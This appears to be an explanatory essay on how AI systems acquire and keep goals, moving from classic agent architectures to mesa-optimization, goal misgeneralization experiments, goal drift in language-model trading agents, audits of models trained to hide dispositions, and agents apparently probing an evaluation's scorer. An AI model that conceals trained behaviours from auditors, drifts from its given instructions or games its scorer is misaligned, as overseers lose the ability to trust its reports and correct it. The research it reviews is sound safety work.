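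The least committed agent never performed best on average. But Tileworld is deliberately artificial, so this result doesn't show that commitment is never harmful. Missing a hole forfeits a few points, and another hole soon appears. In a world where one missed signal could wreck the agent, a strong filter might do much worse, though a lot would depend on the override. The experiment shows that an agent can do better by sometimes not reconsidering whether its goal is still the best one, so a system that revises its goals more often isn't necessarily more rational.

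In these experiments, the researchers gave each agent a fixed level of commitment. An agent would need a further rule to adjust its own level.

### Goals that outlive their parents

So far, an agent has dropped a goal because it achieved it, concluded it was unachievable or lost its reason for it. Subgoals complicate this because the reason for a subgoal is another goal. In GPS and Soar, subgoals remain tied to the goals they serve. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* presents a language in which adopting and dropping goals are actions the agent can take. Dropping a goal also removes any goal that logically implies it. If an agent drops "B is covered", it can't keep "A is on B", since putting A on B would cover B. Proving that another goal remains is harder, because one first has to show that it isn't a subgoal of a goal the agent has just dropped.

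Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS doesn't keep that tie. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes its design, separates *original* goals, which come from outside, from *derived* goals, which the system creates. The system derives a goal B from a goal A when it believes that achieving B will help achieve A. Because B may conflict with something more important, the system first adjusts B's *desire-value*, which measures how strongly all the goals considered so far support B. It pursues B only if this value is high enough. When two goals call for opposite actions, the system follows the one with the higher desire-value, which may be a derived goal.

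Once NARS has derived B, it handles B independently. A can fade or disappear without taking B with it. Suppose a household robot has the original goal of keeping its owner's plants alive. It believes that watering them helps, and derives the goal of keeping the soil wet. If the owner later gives the plants away, the robot might go on watering pots of bare soil. Or the belief might be wrong for some of the plants, and the robot might drown a cactus for the sake of a goal that it derived from keeping the cactus alive. The book calls this *goal alienation*. (A language-model agent that drifts from its instructions may look similar from the outside, but it need not have derived its new aim from the old one.)

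The book defends this apparent fault on two grounds. A system with limited time and memory can't keep track of where every goal came from and check the connection each time it acts. GPS did keep such a record, which could quickly use up its memory. A derived goal may also be worth keeping after its parent has gone, because other goals may come to depend on it. The book's examples include playing games and enjoying music, which may once have served some other end but which people now pursue for fun.

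The book concludes that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence, because a system restricted to goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would do only what its users literally asked. That conclusion seems too strong. A relativised commitment is a middle course, in which an agent can record a reason for each important goal and check only those reasons from time to time. The robot could check whether there are still any plants without tracing the origin of everything it does. This check would detect the problem in the bare-soil example, but not in the cactus example, where the parent goal is still in force and the mistake is in the belief.

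Controlling a system's original goals isn't enough to control what it will pursue, because its derived goals also depend on its beliefs, which depend on its experience. Two copies of NARS with the same original goals could have different goals after a year in different houses, and their designer couldn't predict either set from the program alone.

### Who wrote the rules?

People designed every goal-forming process described so far. Cox and his colleagues gave MIDCA its explanation patterns, and the design of NARS determines how it derives goals from beliefs. A system that could rewrite its own rules for forming goals would face the same regress as a scheduler that selects its own rule for choosing.

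One can conclude from this that forming goals adds nothing new. On this view, MIDCA's goal of clearing the second mine is just a subgoal of keeping ships safe, unusual only because the higher goal belongs to the designers and isn't on MIDCA's list. The function β then works like a larger policy that gives a goal for each situation instead of an action. A programmer who could list the situations in advance could write the goal for each one in a table. Simon's claim that ill-structured problems need no new kind of mechanism fits this view, though he was discussing what programs can do, not whose goals they have.

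Cox thinks the difference matters. He argues that a "genuinely autonomous" system should infer both the explanation and the new goal without waiting for a person to provide more direction. He doesn't discuss the regress, but someone who agrees with him can reply, as in the scheduler's case, that it applies to people too. On this reply, what the system can do with its goals now matters more than where the rules came from.

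If the harbour authority moved the shipping lane so that it contained the first mine and not the second, a planner commanded to clear the second mine would still clear it. MIDCA should now form goals to clear the first mine and avoid the second, because it checks where the lane is. A two-line table that says "clear mines inside the lane, avoid mines outside it" would do the same, so this doesn't yet show that MIDCA has access to a reason. If the authority then closed the harbour for good, the table would go on clearing mines, but a system that represents *why* the lane matters could work out that no ships are coming and drop the goal of clearing it, even if nobody had written a rule for closed harbours.

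Even if that difference doesn't settle who owns the goal, it affects whether the system can drop a goal that no longer serves its purpose, and whether a person can change the goal by telling the system a fact instead of editing its program. The difference is also a matter of degree. A system might be able to revise its goal of clearing mines based on ship safety, but have no way to judge whether ship safety is itself worth pursuing.

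Goals also don't have to form a chain like the one in the regress, where each goal gets its reason from the one above and the first has none. In NARS, several goals together determine how desirable an event is, so a combination of other goals can outweigh an original one. A system with ten goals could examine any one of them in light of the other nine, much as a person who has always wanted a big house might give up the idea because it would leave less time for friends. The system would never have to set aside all its goals at once, or find a first goal that it had chosen for no reason.

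The designer would still have supplied the starting set of goals, and some sets would allow more revision than others. If nine of the ten goals were versions of "please the owner", the system would keep reaching the conclusion the owner preferred, however often it examined the tenth.

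## When does a learned system hold a different goal from the one specified?

The people who built MIDCA and NARS wrote the rules by which those programs form goals. The designer of a learned system specifies only a training objective, a set of training situations, and a learning procedure. If the finished policy pursues a goal, it acquired that goal through training, and the goal may not be the one the designer intended.

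A system can fail to do what a person wants because they specified the wrong goal, or because the system learned a different goal from the one they specified. Suppose someone wants a robot to keep a kitchen clean, and rewards it whenever its camera shows no dirt. A robot that sweeps the crumbs under the fridge earns the full reward. The person specified something other than what they wanted, as did the user who typed "A is on B" while picturing a tower of three. Now suppose the reward is faultless, but all the dirt during training was on the floor. The robot may learn to pursue clean floors instead of the specified goal, and roll past a dirty worktop even though this loses reward.

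A planner can easily have the first gap, but the second is much less likely because its search uses the formula the user typed.

### A score that only selects

A learned version of the 13-row blocks table shows how the second gap arises. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every step on which A is on B, and always starts with all three blocks on the table. Under a policy that puts A onto B and then leaves the blocks alone, only two of the 13 arrangements occur, so the other 11 rows have no effect on the score. Counting "do nothing", the arm has four options in five of those rows and two in the other six, so 4⁵ × 2⁶ = 65,536 different tables earn the same reward. Some of them get A onto B from any start. Others do nothing when C is on A, and some move C onto B and leave it there.

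These tables all earn the same reward, because they behave identically throughout training. Which one the learner ends up with depends on its starting point and how its learning procedure changes the table. Most modern systems use neural networks, which are large webs of adjustable numbers, instead of tables. Training a network in one situation also changes what it does in others, which is how it can handle situations it has never met. But the designer has to hope that the network extends the behaviour to those situations correctly.

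### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do this, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches internally through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The blocks planner fits this definition if passing the goal test counts as a score, but the blocks table doesn't fit it, however well the table works.

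Their account of how a learned system could acquire an objective of its own has four steps:

1. A programmer chooses a criterion, the *base objective*, and a learning algorithm adjusts a network to score well on it.
2. On some tasks, a network that searches through plans scores better than one that doesn't. The algorithm may therefore arrive at a network that searches, even if nobody intended this. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below".
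3. The network's search needs some criterion for ranking plans. This *mesa-objective* is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.
4. Once training ends, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

The base objective is a training objective, and a mesa-objective would be an encoded goal. The *behavioral objective*, the paper's term for the objective an observer would infer from the system's actions, is an ascribed goal. The *outer alignment* problem is to close the gap between the programmer's intentions and the base objective, and the *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

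*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a network that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and the reward is 1 for reaching a door. A network with the goal of reaching something red would earn just as much. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, one network might go to a door and another to a red object, and both might navigate perfectly. The paper also compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. It presents this only as an evocative analogy that probably wouldn't survive intense scrutiny.

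The argument shows that a learned objective could differ from the base objective, but not how often networks acquire objectives. Designers built the planning into the networks that Hubinger and colleagues mention as illustrations. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. If search isn't necessary, a network could competently pursue the wrong goal without being an optimizer in their sense.

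Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objects to the division into two problems. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises the strategy he opposes: capture what we want in a scoring function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that function. He argues that each step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. For instance, a parent's praise can help make a child kind even if it doesn't define kindness exactly and the child also cares about other things.

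### Does training produce systems that aim at reward?

The idea behind this objection comes from an earlier essay, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the action in similar situations. This happens whether or not the robot represents the button.

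Suppose the robot later works out that if it pressed the button, its habit of pressing buttons would grow stronger. Training has so far strengthened its dispositions about rubbish, so Turner sees no reason for it to press. He concludes that such systems won't primarily aim at reward. He also says that reward is only a means of shaping the system, not a statement of a goal. Sutton's hypothesis treats reward as a way to state goals, but even if goals can be stated that way, the trained system needn't aim at reward.

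Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a certain square, and this square is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the square and seeking red things equally.

The researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, the policy "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to do better than "try to complete the task", so training should favour it over time when the two policies would choose different actions. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings and can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

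Steve Byrnes suggested a weaker, more defensible claim, that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Turner himself expects some agents to value reward secondarily, and he restricts his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without a built-in model of the world. Whether a system ends up aiming at reward, at the task or at something that coincided with both depends on the system and its training.

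Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thought it already contained the main point. Turner replied that the paper still calls reward an "objective", and part of their dispute is clearly about words. *Two notions of a goal*, a later essay, uses separate terms for the target states an agent acts towards and the success metrics it learns from. Once a system's training has ended, only the target states still operate. People go on learning all their lives, so both operate in them at once, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

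### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they call the first empirical demonstrations of the second gap. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. They trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

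The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding dangers as skilfully as before. They therefore distinguish *goal misgeneralization* from a loss of ability, which would have made the agent fall into pits or stand still.

An agent that runs to the end will pick up a lot of coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may be only because the agent was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

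Langosco and colleagues set up three other games in the same way:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | The reward is at a yellow diagonal line | There is a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
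| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys were useful in training only for opening chests, so this looks like a subgoal that persisted after it stopped being useful, as in NARS. But NARS derives such goals from beliefs, and nobody has shown that this agent derives goals at all.

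More varied training helps a great deal. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. The original failure is therefore easy to fix once someone knows which two things need separating. (Researchers still used the game to test other remedies, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024).)

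People can disagree about whether the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal or was given an incomplete specification. The reward was for the coin, so judged by the reward code alone, the specification was correct and the agent learned something else. But the designers also chose the training levels, and if those count as part of the specification, it didn't settle whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. The ambiguity is clearer in the maze with shapes, where nothing in training indicated whether yellowness or the diagonal shape mattered. The agent's preference for yellow is wrong only if somebody intended the shape. A person can know what they intend in a new situation, but a training objective affects what the network does there only through how the network generalizes from training.

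### A goal or just habits?

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's objective as moving right. To test whether the objective was instead to move to the end wall, they made that wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

That result also fits the view that the agent had no goal. An agent with the habit "run right, and jump when something is in the way" would carry on past the end of the level, and no particular outcome seems to matter to it. Turner suggests that policies in the early and middle stages of training mostly consist of rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and Hubinger and colleagues describe plants in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for goal-directed behaviour, and say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

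The cheese maze is harder to explain as a simple habit. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends, but this one reached the corner in mazes it hadn't seen before. It might still have learned a large set of rules about which way to turn, like a much bigger version of the blocks table.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization is meant to separate these cases. It applies when the agent gets low reward in the test and a goal explains its path better than a *device*, a fixed rule from observations to actions. In an experiment on a 20-by-20 grid, the definition gave paths to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that moved at random until they met a memorised route. However, the researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes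 impractical in larger environments. The experiment therefore shows that the definition can distinguish the two kinds of path, but it doesn't show which kind the CoinRun agent followed.

Part of the trained system did point to a different objective. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is to come. The critic's estimates help train the actor but aren't used to choose actions. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running. Someone who looked inside the agent for its goal and found only the critic could mistake the critic's estimates for that goal, even though they don't control what the agent does.

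### A plan inside a network

Evidence that an internal structure does control behaviour comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network had an internal memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, and it updated this memory three times before every move. It had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

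The team guessed that a network that plans might track two things about each square: the direction from which the character will next step onto it, and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of their inputs, to predict both from the 32 numbers that make up the network's activity at a square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

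The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with some flaws. In some puzzles, an obvious route appeared first, then a longer one that worked replaced it. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the team made the character stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra updates, the arrows predicted the character's later moves more accurately.

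All this could be true of a network that doesn't use the arrows. A car's speedometer shows how fast the car is going, but pushing the needle to zero won't stop the car. Similarly, a probe can decode information that is a by-product of how the network chooses its moves, or that plays no part in them. Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about finding goals inside networks also concern decoding. Testing whether the network uses a structure requires changing the structure and seeing what happens. Replacing on(A, B) with on(B, C) was such a test for the blocks planner.

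Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the character could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long way. Left alone, the network took the short way. They then edited its activity while it was playing. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size with patterns from untrained probes:

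| Layer edited | Character's route, trained probe | Character's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained edits varied a lot between attempts, but the trained ones did better on average in every case. The researchers specified only where the long route began, and the network found the rest. This is strong evidence that the network contains a plan and acts on it, which makes it much less plausible that habits alone explain this agent's behavior.

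But they edited only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. The experiment therefore shows more about how the network represents means than how it represents its goal. Nobody has isolated a structure for "every box on a target" and replaced it with another condition, so it is unclear whether the network represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The evidence that it evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

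### Three candidates in a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and with suitable software it can also act, for example by placing orders. People call three different things its goal:

- The training objective. At first this is usually to predict existing text, and later to produce answers that score well with human raters or on set tasks.
- The instruction in the prompt, such as "maximise profits", which the model reads every time it runs.
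- A lasting disposition, which is a tendency that training has left in the model and that appears under many different prompts. An example is a habit of flattering users.

A prompt is more like the planner's formula than like a reward. If a user replaces "maximise profits" with "minimise emissions", the model can make different trades without further training, so the instruction is a reasonable candidate for an encoded goal. But the planner's goal test uses no information about what the user wants except the formula, whereas a language model processes its instruction together with the rest of the conversation.

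Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well models keep to such an instruction. Each of four models played a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. A *system prompt*, a standing instruction given at the start, set a goal of either high profits or low emissions. News items and emails then put pressure on the model to act against that goal, but never ordered it to change the goal. The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If the model puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

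The models drifted whichever goal they were given, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The scores fell considerably when the prompt called the goal "your one and only goal" and told the model to ignore the other.

In a harder test, the models' instructions were to pursue profit until the fund met a certain condition and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with up to 64 such steps, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

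The instruction gets further away as the conversation grows, but this seems to explain only part of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the model's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that models continue the pattern of behaviour already in the conversation, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

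Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps. The team then gave them the conversation of a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, presented as their own history, and had them continue from there. Several then drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some models identified the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

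In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length before answering usually switched to low emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

If the instruction were these models' goal in the way the formula is the planner's, changing the instruction should change what they do. But for some models, a long record of apparently pursuing one goal can outweigh an explicit instruction to pursue another. These models may be treating the record as evidence of what they are meant to do, much as someone who takes over a colleague's desk might infer from the files what the firm wants, so they need not have acquired a new goal. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting after a takeover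 once the prompt stated clearly that the requirement to use the whole budget included the shares already held. Other models improved little or not at all.

### Dispositions that a model doesn't report

Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts and left goals acquired in training to other researchers. A goal acquired in training is a disposition, which is harder to study because no sentence states it and the model may not describe it accurately. One approach is to train a model to have a known disposition and see whether an investigator can find it.

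Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this on a large scale in *AuditBench* (2026), using some techniques from Samuel Marks and colleagues' 2025 work on auditing models. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

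The second round of training greatly reduced how often the models confessed, while the behaviour itself remained. What a model says about its goals is therefore weak evidence on its own, since training can change the report without removing the disposition. (In the stock market, the models' statements about their goals had matched their trades fairly well, but nobody had trained them to hide anything.)

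The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool, which had the target continue many varied pieces of text outside the usual chat format, this rose to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations.

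Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on demonstration-trained models they made hardly any difference. The small gains may be due more to the investigator's limitations than to what the networks contain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used a tool too little or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence.

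It is unclear whether these models have hidden *goals*. A secret loyalty sounds like a goal, but flattery could easily be a habit, and the benchmark measures only behaviour in both cases. Every model also received a prompt telling it that it was a fictional system called PRISM-4, so one could say that the disposition belongs to a character the network has learned to play. But the prompt did not mention the behaviour, so the tendency itself must have come from training.

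### Agents and their scorer

Outside such experiments, nobody can check inferences about a system's learned dispositions against a known answer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises, agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

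Several goals would explain this. The agents may have been aiming at a high score and trying to understand the scorer in order to get one, which would be close to the reward-seeking that Christiano expected and Turner doubted. They may have been trying to carry out their instructions and looking for what counted as success. Or training on many scored tasks may have left them disposed to investigate scorers as an end in itself, as the maze agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

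These explanations predict different behaviour if an agent learns that nobody will score its work. An agent that aims at the score should lose its reason to continue, while one that follows its instructions should continue the task. An agent with the third disposition should keep examining the scorer.
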